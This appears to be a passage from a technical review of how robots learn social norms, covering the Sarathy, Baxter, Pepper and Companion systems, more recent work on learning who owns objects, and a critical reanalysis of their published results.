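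Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, treat the two numbers as bounds. Of all the probabilities consistent with the evidence, belief is the lowest and plausibility the highest. Their rule for updating on new evidence keeps this meaning, which Dempster's rule sometimes loses. They illustrate the difference with an old puzzle. One of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, has been pardoned at random, and the other two will die. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer says *b*.

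If *c* has the pardon, the jailer had to say *b*. If *a* has it, he could have named either *b* or *c*, and nobody knows how he would choose. *a*'s chance of having the pardon is now 1/2 if the jailer would always say *b* in that case, and zero if he would always say *c*. Fagin and Halpern's rule gives the range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as if the jailer named *b* whenever he could, and so ignores the uncertainty about how he chooses. Sarathy and his co-authors use Fagin and Halpern's rule.

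### A norm with two numbers attached

The algorithm stores a norm in the form

𝔻_C^[α, β] A

which says that in context *C*, action *A* is obligatory, forbidden or permissible, with belief α and plausibility β. Sarathy and colleagues give some invented norms for a library. An obligation to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], so the evidence for it is strong. An obligation to talk has [0, 0.3], so the evidence is against it. A ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6], which leaves the question open.

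Norms that share a context and a deontic type form a *norm frame*, such as everything one may do in a library. The algorithm learns one frame at a time. Each example consists of a source, its verdict on each norm in the frame (yes, no or unknown) and a weight for its reliability. The source could be a sign or a passer-by, but in the tests every source was a survey participant, and all had the same weight.

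Six actions in a frame can have 2⁶ = 64 different sets of yes-or-no verdicts, and 14 actions can have 16,384. The algorithm rules out none of these sets, so it cannot use the verdict on one action to predict the verdict on another. The care robot that assumed nothing about its thirty questions had the same problem, since an answer about the radio did not help it with the vacuum cleaner.

### One answer at a time

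Each new answer moves both numbers:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new answer

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the new answer

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Updating by a weighted sum goes back to Kulasekere, Premaratne and colleagues (2004), in *Conditioning and updating evidence*, who describe the choice of weights as a way to account for the inertia of the old evidence and its flexibility. Fagin and Halpern's rule supplies the last term. For a norm *N* and a person's set of answers *d*, it is

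Bel(*N* | *d*) = Bel(*N* and *d*) / [Bel(*N* and *d*) + Pl(*d* without *N*)]

The fraction simplifies when the person has answered every question. If she said yes to *N*, no part of her answers leaves *N* out, so the second term in the denominator is zero and the fraction equals 1. If she said no, the numerator is zero and so is the fraction. The plausibility takes the same values, so a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The person's reliability cancels out of the fraction, so a designer who wants an unreliable person to count for less has to lower p₂ for that person.

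Say the robot asks one person after another whether talking is allowed, with p₂ at 0.1 and p₁ at 0.9.

| Answer | Belief | Plausibility | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Yes | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| No | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

Every answer shrinks both numbers by a tenth, and a yes then adds 0.1 to each. The gap between them therefore shrinks by a tenth whether the answer is yes or no, and after *n* complete answers its width is p₁ⁿ.

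At this setting, belief passes 0.9 only after 22 yes answers in a row. With p₂ at 0.5, it passes 0.9 after four, but a single no then cuts it from 0.94 to 0.47. At the first setting, one no would lower belief only from 0.90 to 0.81, and it would take six noes in a row to bring it below 0.5.

The designer thus decides how fast the algorithm learns before anyone has answered a question. *What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020) uses the same norm format on the humanoid robot Pepper, but lets the first answer set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0]. Pepper needs one example per norm, as a three-year-old sometimes does, but only because its designers chose to have it treat the first person's answer as certain.

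The order of the answers also matters. Suppose 15 people say yes and 15 say no, with p₂ at 0.1. The final interval is [0.16, 0.21] if the yes answers come first and [0.79, 0.84] if they come last. Both intervals are narrow, and neither contains 0.5, the share of people who said yes. The thirtieth answer has about 21 times the weight of the first. Giving recent answers more weight helps when a household has just changed its rules, but it underuses good earlier evidence when the rules are stable.

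The algorithm gradually forgets norms that people don't mention. If somebody gives verdicts on other actions but none on talking, the rule returns [0, 1] for talking, and the update mixes this into the existing interval. An interval of [0.90, 1.00], for example, widens to [0.81, 1.00].

### From the library into the boardroom

In an initial test, the algorithm processed 30 people's answers about six actions in each of two places, a library and a jogging path. Four of the actions (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) were the same in both, and the algorithm learned, for example, that running is fine on the path but not in the library. Its intervals narrowed towards the share of people who had said yes. Sarathy and colleagues also ran the same answers through the algorithm repeatedly in random orders and got similar estimates. Repetition is risky with this update, however, because each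 pass narrows the interval as if 30 new people had answered.

The companion paper made the task harder by changing the context during learning. Two simulated agents walk from a library into a boardroom. Survey answers stand in for what the agents observe, first for the library and then for the boardroom. One agent always knows which room it is in, while the other is unsure only near the threshold.

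Sarathy and colleagues had survey answers about reading, listening, talking and walking in both the library and the boardroom, but about computers only in the library and drinking only in the boardroom. The table leaves out reading and listening, which nearly all respondents considered allowed in both rooms.

| Permission | People who said yes | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure at the threshold |
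|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | 0.27–0.64 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.69–0.91 |
| Walking, library | 91% | 0.57–0.94 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | 0.21–0.57 | 0.33–0.55 |
| Using computers, library | 95% | 0.60–0.96 | 0.36–0.98 |
| Using computers, boardroom | no answers | 0–1 | 0.13–0.99 |
| Drinking, library | no answers | 0–1 | 0.29–0.89 |
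| Drinking, boardroom | 72% | 0.44–0.81 | 0.44–0.81 |

The agent that had information about which room it was in kept the two sets of norms separate. Its uncertainty interval also stayed at [0, 1] where it had no evidence, as Dempster-Shafer theory is meant to allow.

The width of this agent's intervals depends only on how much evidence has come in, as the formula p₁ⁿ implies, while disagreement among people shifts the interval down or up. Wherever the agent had any answers, the interval is between 0.36 and 0.38 wide. Everyone agreed that reading is allowed in the library, and people were split over talking there, yet the two intervals are equally wide. Sarathy and his co-authors write that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among people, but their table doesn't support this.

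Simple arithmetic reproduces all ten of this agent's intervals to within 0.02, without running the algorithm. The belief is 0.63 times the share of people who said yes, and the plausibility is the belief plus 0.37. For talking in the library, this gives 0.26 and 0.63, against the published 0.27 and 0.64. An interval made this way always contains the share it started from, so the fact that all ten do is not evidence that the algorithm works well. The middle of the interval is not a good estimate of the share, although the paper uses it as one. For reading in the library, where everyone said yes, the middle is 0.82.

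### How the unsure agent went wrong

Sarathy and his co-authors expected an agent unsure of its context to be less certain about the norms. They also expected it to count observations made at the threshold towards both rooms, which would give it more data and narrow its intervals. These two effects oppose each other, and the second was larger for the four actions with answers in both rooms. The unsure agent's intervals for those actions are about 0.22 wide, compared with 0.37 for the other agent.

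The unsure agent's intervals also exclude six of the survey's ten shares, though two of these by only 0.01. The largest error is for walking in the library, which 91% of people allowed but for which the agent's plausibility is only 0.67. The agent errs in the other direction on talking in the library, which 42% allowed but for which its interval starts at 0.57.

The published figures are enough to trace the mistake about talking. The unsure agent's interval is 0.22 wide, which is 0.59 times the sure agent's 0.37, so the extra answers shrank the interval by a further factor of 0.59. In this kind of update, those answers therefore carry the remaining 0.41 of the weight. Everybody said that talking is allowed in a boardroom, so the answers add the full 0.41 to both ends of the interval. Multiplying the sure agent's interval for talking in the library, [0.27, 0.64], by 0.59 and adding 0.41 gives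 [0.57, 0.79], almost exactly the unsure agent's interval. About 70% of the unsure agent's belief that one may talk in the library therefore comes from answers about the boardroom.

The stray answers affected the library norm most because they came last, when the library answers had already started to fade. In the boardroom, the stray library answers came first, and later answers mostly overwrote them.

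Nobody in the data had said anything about drinking in the library, but the unsure agent formed some belief (0.29) that it is allowed there. Dividing that by the total weight of its evidence, 0.40, gives 0.73, close to the boardroom's 72%. The agent over-learned by applying evidence from the boardroom to the library. A care robot standing in the doorway between the kitchen and the study could make the same mistake if it saw the family eating in the kitchen and concluded that food is allowed in the study.

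Dempster-Shafer theory can represent this doubt better than the test did. An agent that is 60% sure it is in the library could put 0.6 of an answer's mass on the answer and leave 0.4 undecided. If all the agent's evidence were that doubtful, the interval would stay at least 0.4 wide no matter how many people it heard from.

The paper also suggests that agents could find their disagreements by comparing intervals, and could treat overlapping intervals as agreement. By that test these two agents agree about everything, since all twelve pairs of intervals overlap. A more precise comparison, such as one between the shares that the intervals imply, is needed to show that one agent puts talking in the library at about 43% and the other at about 72%.

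### What a simple count would do

A Bayesian learner could handle the same answers by counting them. If it starts by treating every possible share of yes answers as equally likely, its estimate of the share after *y* yes answers out of *n* is (*y* + 1) / (*n* + 2). It can also calculate the uncertainty in that estimate. After 30 people have all said yes, there is a 95% probability that the share lies between 0.89 and 1.00. After 15 have said yes and 15 no, the 95% range is about 0.33 to 0.67, three times as wide.

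Keeping counts thus also lets the learner tell ignorance from disagreement, which a learner that stores only a single probability cannot do. Counting gives early and late answers the same weight, but a designer who wants old answers to fade can shrink the old counts a little with each new answer. When the learner is 60% sure it is in the library, it can add 0.6 of an answer to the library's count and 0.4 to the boardroom's. This is an approximation, and some answers would still end up in the wrong room, but no answer would count as more than one.

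Sarathy and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring Dempster-Shafer theory: it doesn't require a prior, and it can represent evidence that leaves several possibilities open. Avoiding a prior helps less than it seems to, because the algorithm still needs a value for p₂, and that choice affects the result at least as much. A prior can also be useful. Malle and colleagues (2019) argue that designers will have to give a robot starting estimates of how many people follow each norm. With a method based on counting answers, designers can easily do this by adding imaginary ones, say eight yes and two no, before the robot meets anyone.

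The theory can represent partial evidence, such as a torn sign that reads "No food or" and leaves the rest of the rule open. A plain count has no natural way to include such evidence. The survey answers contained no partial evidence apart from missing answers, so the tests didn't show this advantage over counting.

### What the algorithm had to be given

Each example in these tests consists of one person's judgments of the six actions in a frame. The jogging-path test used 30 people per scene. For the boardroom test, Sarathy and his co-authors report neither the number of people nor p₁ and p₂. The width of 0.37 is consistent with 30 judgments weighted about 1/30 each, but also with nine or ten weighted 0.1 each.

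The researchers supplied the candidate rules, choosing the actions from those people had listed in the earlier survey, so the algorithm never had to detect or name an action. They also supplied the contexts. One agent always had the correct label, and the other was unsure only between two rooms it already knew. Real contexts are harder to identify because they also depend on the occasion and on who is present.

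The algorithm could not apply what it learned to new actions or places, because it keeps a separate record for each action in each place. An answer about talking in the library doesn't affect the record for whispering there or for talking in the reading room next door. With p₂ at 0.1 and unanimous answers, the care robot would need 30 × 22 = 660 answers to reach a belief of 0.9 on all thirty of its questions. The tests also did not measure how well the learned norms fit the opinions of people outside the survey. The target shares came from the same survey answers that the algorithm had processed, so a close match shows only that the averaging works.

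The algorithm benefited most from having verdicts as evidence. Both papers describe the task as learning from observation, and in their format a person who is reading counts as a yes for reading. But a robot that actually watched people in a library would record a yes whenever somebody talked and no verdict on talking from those who kept quiet. A missing verdict widens the interval towards [0, 1] rather than moving it towards a no. A few chatty visitors could therefore lead the robot to conclude that talking is allowed. Silence from later visitors would make it less sure, but only a sign or a rebuke could count as a no and lower the plausibility.

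The format is flexible. *DS Theoretic Learning of ISA Comprehension Norms*, for example, reuses the algorithm for the norms by which people understand indirect requests. But the format can only represent norms about actions that somebody has already defined. This may explain the most awkward result in the data, that 42% of people said talking is allowed in a library. Sarathy and colleagues open their paper with a person whose phone rings in a library. He whispers "hold on", goes outside and takes the call in a normal voice. The whisper and the call are both talking, but only the whisper is acceptable in the library. The 42% may have imagined whispering, while the others imagined a conversation. If so, more answers about "talking" would not settle the question, and the robot would need to ask about whispering separately.

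## Robot trials: learning ownership rules and room rules from a person

The survey algorithm kept a separate record for each action in each place, so it could not apply a verdict on one case to another. A robot that turned verdicts into general rules, such as "leave other people's things alone", could need far fewer of them. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that does this and ran it on a Baxter, a two-armed robot that handles objects on a table. A year later, Ayub and Wagner steered a Pepper robot around a university campus and had it ask questions in each room. Both robots learned from a person standing next to them and, unlike the survey algorithm, had to recognise what was in front of their cameras.

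### What the Baxter stores

The care robot may be free to throw away one of two identical mugs and not the other, and no camera can show it the difference. It needs facts about owners as well as rules. Tan and colleagues gave their system three stores:

- General rules. Each one forbids an action under certain conditions, for example "forbid throwing away if somebody owns the object". The robot treats anything that no rule forbids as allowed.
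- Verdicts on single objects. "Don't throw this wallet away" goes here. So do exceptions, such as a favourite pencil that stays off limits although the robot may handle everything else its owner has.
- Probable owners. For every object and every person, the robot keeps a probability that the person owns the object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people own some things jointly.

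The robot's uncertainty about who owns an object affects how strongly a rule applies to it. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and Alexis is the only person it knows, the rule against throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. Whether the robot leaves the wallet alone depends on a threshold that the user sets.

### From a verdict to a rule

The robot learns general rules by *rule induction*, building an explicit rule that covers the forbidden cases and leaves out the allowed ones. Most rule-induction programs work through a large, fixed set of cases, but a household robot hears about one case at a time, and sometimes a person states the rule directly. Tan and his co-authors therefore wrote four procedures, one for each kind of thing a person might tell the robot.

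| What the robot hears | Where it starts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| An action is forbidden on this object | A rule that forbids the action on everything | Adds conditions until the rule covers as few allowed objects as possible, then stores it |
| An action is allowed on this object | Each stored rule that wrongly covers the object | Finds an exception that includes the object and as few forbidden ones as possible, then cuts it out of the rule |
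| A stated prohibition | The rule as stated | Adds conditions if the rule would cover objects already known to be allowed, then stores it |
| A stated permission | The permission as stated | Narrows it until it covers as few forbidden objects as possible, then cuts it out of every stored rule |

In each case the robot tries conditions from a fixed vocabulary, including the object's owner, its colour and the area it lies in. It keeps the best few candidates as it goes and discards the result if too many errors remain.

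Suppose the daughter tells the care robot not to throw away the grandmother's grey newspaper. The first procedure starts from the rule "throw nothing away". The robot has no allowed objects on record, so the rule makes no errors and the robot has no reason to narrow it. Then the daughter lets it throw away a white milk carton that nobody owns. The second procedure needs an exception that covers the carton but not the newspaper. "Things nobody owns" works, and leaves a sensible rule against throwing away owned things. "White things" fits just as well, but leaves a rule against throwing away anything that isn't white. The robot needs a third verdict to choose between these exceptions, such as the daughter stopping it from throwing away the grandson's white exercise book.

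This scoring has no equivalent of the size principle. After ten forbidden newspapers in a row, a person would suspect a rule about newspapers, but under the first procedure a ban on everything would continue to fit perfectly until somebody allowed something.

### "Don't, that's Casey's!"

Tan and his co-authors explain the system with an example in which a cleaning robot reaches for a mug to take it to the sink, and somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

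The robot stores each piece of information separately. It records that Casey owns the mug and that it must not pick the mug up. It uses the third procedure to process the general rule, "forbid picking up if Casey owns the object". If the robot already knows that it may pick up Casey's umbrella in the hall, it looks for a condition that exempts the umbrella from the rule, such as one about the area.

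The claim about the mug also helps the robot guess who owns other objects. A classifier estimates each object's owner from its position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. If Casey used a plate beside the mug a minute ago, the classifier will now probably count the plate as Casey's, so the new rule covers it even though nobody mentioned it. One sentence can therefore protect several objects, as long as the robot guesses their owners correctly.

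The robot narrows a stated rule where necessary but never widens it. Tan and his co-authors base this on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. People leave out details that the situation supplies, so "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", but they almost never say "my stuff" when they mean everybody's. The robot will therefore leave Casey's things alone but still throw out the grandmother's newspaper. To infer a rule about everyone's property on its own, it needs verdicts on objects with different owners. By contrast, the five- to eight-year-olds in the study about the island of Hibbles and Glerks extended a rule to the second group about half the time.

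### A rebuke as evidence of ownership

A robot that already knows the rule can use it in reverse. If it may not throw away owned objects and somebody stops it from throwing away a notebook, the notebook probably belongs to someone. Tan and colleagues use Bayes' rule for this:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the classifier gives the notebook a 0.3 chance of having an owner. The rule forbids throwing away anything that is owned, so P(forbidden | owned) is 1. If no other rule could explain the rebuke, P(forbidden) is also 0.3, and a single "no" raises the probability of ownership to (1 × 0.3) / 0.3 = 1.

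Suppose other rules also forbid throwing away 20% of unowned objects, perhaps because they are recyclable. Then P(forbidden) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the probability of ownership rises only to 0.3 / 0.44 = 0.68. The first estimate was higher because the robot assumed its list of rules was complete, which is risky for a robot in its first week.

With two possible owners, the robot learns less about each from a rebuke. If Casey and Alexis each have an independent 0.3 chance of owning the notebook, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. After the rebuke, each person's probability of owning it rises to 0.3 / 0.51, or about 0.59.

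When a person unexpectedly rebukes the robot, it may be wrong about who owns the object or about the rules. Ideally it would weigh both possibilities together, but that requires a prior over all possible rules, and Tan and his co-authors had no principled way to set one. Instead, they used a rule of thumb in which the robot looks for new rules if more than 10% of people's verdicts conflict with its current ones. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its estimate of who the owner is. With nine or fewer verdicts, a single conflict always exceeds 10%, so while the robot is learning from a few examples, it responds to every conflict by looking for new rules rather than reconsidering who owns the object.

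### Twenty simulated blocks

Most of the evidence for the system comes from simulation, with 20 coloured blocks and three simulated people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules: don't throw away anything that somebody owns, don't pick up anything that the second person owns, and don't collect anything red. Tan and colleagues varied how many blocks the robot received verdicts on, and whether it knew the owners for certain or only with 40% to 80% confidence. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

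| Verdicts per action | Rule accuracy, owners known | Rule accuracy, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 76.1% |

The paper compares these figures with a robot that allows everything, which is right 58.3% of the time. This is a weak baseline. For each of the three actions, about three quarters of the blocks have the same correct answer, so a robot that learned only whether an action is usually forbidden would score about 75%. With five verdicts, the system scored barely higher than that. It did better on F1, which measures how well a robot finds the forbidden blocks without false alarms. The learned rules scored 0.52, compared with about 0.29 for the robot that knows only the usual answer. So the system learned something from five verdicts, but when Tan and his co-authors read the rules it had written under such conditions, many differed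 considerably from the true ones. With ten verdicts and known owners, the rules generally matched the true ones in meaning.

In a second test, the robot learned the owners of half the blocks and guessed the rest with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for answering "not theirs" every time. Inferring owners from rebukes added nothing, because the robot received ownership information along with the verdicts. The paper reports no results for the case this inference is meant for, where people object without saying who owns the object. Its stated reason is that the answer follows from Bayes' rule.

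In the most realistic test, the robot worked through all 20 blocks, starting with no rules and being corrected after each mistake. It made 6.30 mistakes on average when told to collect everything and 6.32 when told to throw everything away. A robot that allowed everything would have made 8.75 and 15. A robot that always refused would have done better than the learner on the second task, with five mistakes, because only five blocks were fit to throw away. The number of mistakes alone is a poor way to score this task, since a robot that always refused would be useless, while the learner finished with a rule accuracy of 87.7%.

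### Three scenes on video

The physical Baxter appears in three filmed scenes. In the first, a user called Xuan asks it to clear the table, then stops it with "No Baxter, that's mine!" as it is about to discard a red object. The robot finishes the job without touching the other red objects, because it correctly infers that they are also Xuan's. In the second, another user, Jake, tells it to throw away one of Xuan's objects. It apologises and refuses. Jake then claims that the object is his alone, and the robot throws it away.

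That last step shows a gap in the design. The robot has no way to question a speaker's claim of ownership, so anyone who falsely says "that's mine", such as the grandson who enjoys ordering the care robot about, can have it destroy other people's belongings.

In the third scene, the robot already knows who owns each block. A person forbids it to pick up three owned blocks and allows it to pick up an unowned one. The robot learns from these four examples that it may not pick up anyone's blocks, and it refuses to pick up the next owned block. The paper gives no success rates for the physical robot.

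Each example given to the robot was a verdict on one object, a stated rule or a claim of ownership. The designers chose the conditions that a rule could contain, so the robot could not learn a rule about sentimental value, for example. The relevant context was mostly who owned the object, which the robot identified from claims or inferred from the object's position, colour and recent use. It applied what it learned to any object that met the same conditions, including objects nobody had mentioned, and so generalized much further than the survey algorithm. But it could learn only prohibitions on its own actions, and it could not represent borrowing.

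### Pepper asks three questions per room

Ayub and Wagner wanted a robot to recognise which kind of room it was in and learn what it may do there. The Baxter had stayed at its table, but they took their robot, Pepper, to ten locations at Penn State, two each of five kinds: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen.

At each location, Pepper filmed the room for about 20 seconds while turning its head. A neural network that had already trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs of places, turned each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists. Pepper grouped the lists into clusters and stored only the centre and spread of each cluster. To recognise a room, it used a small classifier, which it retrained at each stop. Training only on the newest room would have made the classifier forget the earlier ones, so Pepper generated artificial examples of those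 rooms from the stored clusters. A room far from every known cluster counted as a new kind. (The paper describes this comparison the wrong way round, with a short distance marking a new kind of room.)

Pepper then announced its guess, and the experimenter typed in the correct label. Pepper was right at four of the five locations that were new kinds of room and four of the five that were second examples of a known kind. The task isn't trivial, since two bathrooms on the same campus looked very different, but one more or one fewer error would change either score by 20 percentage points.

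Pepper then asked about the room's norms, choosing up to three actions at random from a set of six (talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking). Ayub and Wagner set the limit of three arbitrarily, to avoid annoying people. The experimenter typed yes or no, and Pepper stored each answer as an uncertainty interval for that action in that kind of room, the same format the survey algorithm used. The whole stop took about a minute, including ten seconds for the questions.

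By the end, Pepper had intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of action and kind of room. Of these, 18 show complete certainty, [1, 1] or [0, 0], and six are mixed. The certainty means little, because each of those 18 intervals rests on a single answer. Pepper could ask at most three questions in each of ten locations, or 30 in total. Getting a first answer for each of the 24 combinations took 24 questions, which left at most six repeats. A mixed interval requires two different answers, so the six mixed intervals account for all six repeats, and Pepper got the opposite answer every time it asked the same question in a second room of the same kind.

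The rooms may have had different rules, or the experimenter may have varied the answers because they were based on earlier norm studies in which people disagreed about some of these actions. Either way, each of the 18 certain intervals rests on a single answer that Pepper never checked. The same two answers can also produce a mixed interval that leans towards no or towards yes, depending on which room Pepper visited first. The experimenter said that Pepper was not allowed to talk quietly in the first library but was allowed to in the second, and Pepper stored [0, 0.5]. Other pairs of contradictory answers became [0.5, 1], presumably because the yes came first.

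Each answer counted as one example, and Pepper received six for each kind of room. Ayub and Wagner supplied the actions, and the experimenter confirmed the context by typing the label, so Pepper never stored an answer under the wrong kind of room, even when it guessed the room wrong. What Pepper learned in one library carried over to another, but not to other kinds of room. The experimenter said no to talking loudly in all five kinds, and Pepper had to ask about it separately in each, which took five of its 30 questions. It would have had to ask again in a sixth kind. Pepper did not use the norms to decide how to behave, which Ayub and Wagner left for later work.

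### Newer robots know more about owners than about rules

Robots have since become much better at finding out who owns what. In *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026), a four-legged Spot robot learns who owns objects by watching how people use them. It recognises the same people and objects across days, and a vision model labels what each person does with each object. A language model then infers each object's owner from this record, giving more weight to drinking from a mug than to sitting near it, and more to repeated use by one person than to a single touch. The answer can be a name, "shared" or "unknown".

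In an office, the researchers gave Spot commands such as "Go to Simba's ball". The robot reached the right object in 37 of 40 runs on the four tasks that depended on ownership. The system's main weakness is telling people apart. It correctly answered 84% of 30 ownership questions about three hours of sitcom footage, but only 50% when the researchers swapped half of the identities.

*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person using an object may not own it. A child at a computer may be borrowing it from a parent, and the paper counts the Baxter system among those that can't tell the difference. Its own method gives a language model each person's role and occupation as well as the history of use, and the robot asks a question only when several owners remain plausible. In a simulated home, it identified exactly the right owners for 98.8% of objects.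 The robot in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* also asks questions selectively. It first sets aside objects that people usually share, then asks the question it expects to be most informative. In a simulated home and a real laboratory, it needed fewer questions than the methods it was compared with.

All three systems improve on the Baxter's store of probable owners. None of them learns what an owner may forbid.

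Other physical robots learn from corrections, but about safety or personal taste. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), people tell a moving robot to keep out of an area behind caution tape or away from spilled coffee, and it adjusts its controller immediately. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman (2025) had a person flag unsafe behaviour, and the system used those flags to learn a region to avoid. Feldman tested it in 30 quadcopter flights across six tasks. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot that still applies a user's dietary preference after a restart, when the user says only "Make me a sandwich", and follows the new preference once the user has changed it.

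### How far does "Not there" reach?

The recent work closest to the Baxter's four procedures is *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which was done only in simulation. The paper describes a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and is told, "Not there." The correction could mean that the household wants drinks kept away from laptops or away from edges. If somebody then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the laptop rule would allow the glass in its old spot, but the edge rule would still forbid it.

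The learner first checks its memory for a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, and reuses that verdict if it finds one. Otherwise, it combines three predictions: one from similar memories, one from about 1,800 candidate rules that the designers' grammar generates, and one from a simple statistical model for requirements that those rules can't express. It gives more weight to sources whose predictions have better matched earlier verdicts.

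The most complete test used a simulated robot that had to choose which of three or four items to push, according to a hidden rule. At each of six sites, it got a verdict on every item in the first four jobs, then did 20 scored jobs in which it normally got a verdict only on the item it pushed. It could also ask up to three questions. The robot received 208 verdicts in total, or about 35 per site. It completed 96 of the 120 scored jobs acceptably, compared with 94 for an agent built on the language model gpt-6.1-sol, with a memory and rule notes it could edit.

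Zhang and his co-authors also distinguish a push that failed from a push that was wrong, so that the robot doesn't learn a false rule when a push fails. The difference is sizeable. The robot would have succeeded in 108 jobs if judged by movement alone.

The learner did worse when the hidden rule changed without warning, completing 21 of 30 jobs and choosing nine wrong items, while the language-model agent completed 23 and chose four. In separate tests on 150 sites, without a moving robot, the full method beat plain memory by 0.074 points per job, on a scale where a perfect learner scored about 0.86. One of the method's simpler versions gained 0.131 points when it was given the objects' true positions and colours instead of those it read from the images, a larger gain than the full method's over plain memory.

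*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses the same problem by using what the person says. It uses a language model to classify each correction as adding a new feature for the robot to consider, widening an existing one or marking one as irrelevant. A person who says "Not so close to the laptop" instead of "Not there" makes clear which object the robot should keep away from. The user study also took place in simulation, with only feasibility checks on a physical arm.

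### What a few objects or rooms can establish

A single filmed demonstration is enough to show that the parts can work together. The Baxter robot heard a rebuke, stored it, applied it to other objects and refused a later command, which nobody could have assumed would work before 2019.

In the first Baxter scene, the objects the robot avoided were red and also belonged to Xuan, so a robot with a rule about red things would have behaved the same way as one with a rule about Xuan's things. The paper reports what the robot had stored, but the filmed behaviour alone doesn't show which rule it learned. Showing that would have taken a red object that belonged to someone else and a blue one that belonged to Xuan, rather than more runs with the same objects.

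Small trials also provide little evidence of reliability. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, four correct rooms out of five give a 95% range of 36% to 96% for the true rate. Spot succeeded 10 times out of 10 on one task and 9 out of 10 on another, which doesn't show that the first is easier. Rejecting a true success rate of 95% or lower at the usual 5% significance level would require 59 successes in a row. Those runs would also have to vary, since ten trips through the same office share its lighting, furniture and people.

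The choice of teacher matters as much as the number of runs. An experimenter who knew the six actions answered each of Pepper's questions with a clear yes or no, and Ayub and Wagner acknowledge that they assume correct answers. The simulated people in the Baxter tests always answered correctly, and the simulated feedback in Zhang and colleagues' tests was always correct too. A norm also has to be shared, and one experimenter can't show a robot whether anyone else in the building agrees. In the care robot's house, the daughter might forbid something that the grandmother allows, but neither robot trial included a second person who disagreed about a rule.

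## Cognitive architectures that learn norms from language

The Baxter robot could accept a prohibition stated outright, and no other kind of example teaches as much with so little effort. One sentence about noise could answer all thirty of the care robot's questions, but only if the robot can turn that sentence into a rule it can store, compare with what other people have said, and act on.

Learning norms from language takes several abilities. A *cognitive architecture* is a single software system that combines language, memory, reasoning and action so that they all draw on the same knowledge. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, used an architecture called Companion. Its knowledge base holds a large hierarchy of everyday actions and places, which the system uses to work out what a sentence is about.

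### From "Do not eat on the bus" to a stored norm

Companion stores a norm as a *frame*, a record with four slots: the behaviour, the context, the evaluation (the norm's deontic type, which is required, optional or forbidden) and the prevalence, which ranges from "continuously" to "never". Because evaluation and prevalence are separate, the system can store both that people sometimes steal and that stealing is forbidden.

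A friend's instruction, "Do not eat on the bus", goes through three steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into logical statements. There is an eating event, somebody performs it, it happens on a bus, and a "not" applies to the whole.
2. Hand-written rules check whether the sentence introduces a norm. The "not" in front of a command gives the evaluation "forbidden". Eating qualifies as a behaviour because the knowledge base lists it as a kind of action, and the bus fills the context slot.
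3. The system searches its memory for a frame with the same behaviour and context. If it finds one, it adds the friend's sentence as further evidence. If not, it stores the new frame.

The second step also resolves ambiguous words. In "You can run in the park", "run" could describe how a liquid flows, but the rules allow only meanings that describe something a person can do.

The evaluation depends mostly on the verb. "Should", "must" and plain commands mean the behaviour is required, "can" and "may" that it is optional, and "should not", "cannot" and "do not" that it is forbidden. Required behaviour is also permitted, but Olson and Forbus assume that a speaker who says "can" or "may" would have said "must" if they meant it.

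The system handles missing contexts less well. If a sentence names no place, the system fills the context slot with the most general location it has. This works for "You should not steal", but a driver who shouts "Don't eat!" on a bus is banning eating only on the bus, and the system would store the ban as a general one. The system would do even worse with the daughter's "Not while she's in there!", because the sentence names no action and the context slot holds places rather than who is present.

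### Five people disagree about the bus

Olson and Forbus give an example in which five sources address the same question: a bus driver, two friends, a stranger and a sign. The system assigns 0.9 of each statement's belief mass to one evaluation and leaves 0.1 undecided, so it treats no source as fully reliable.

It combines the statements with *Dempster's rule*, which multiplies the masses of two sources, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The driver says that eating is optional and the first friend says that it is forbidden. This gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for optional, the same for forbidden, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for undecided. The remaining 0.81 is contradictory and is discarded. Dividing the other three masses by their sum, 0.19, gives 0.47 for optional, 0.47 for forbidden and 0.05 for undecided.

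The system accepts an evaluation when the midpoint of its uncertainty interval reaches 0.9. Applying this rule to all five statements gives the following results.

| Latest statement | Interval for "eating is allowed" | What the system accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: "You may eat on the bus." | 0.90–1.00 | Eating is optional |
| Friend: "You should not eat on the bus." | 0.47–0.53 | Only that eating isn't required |
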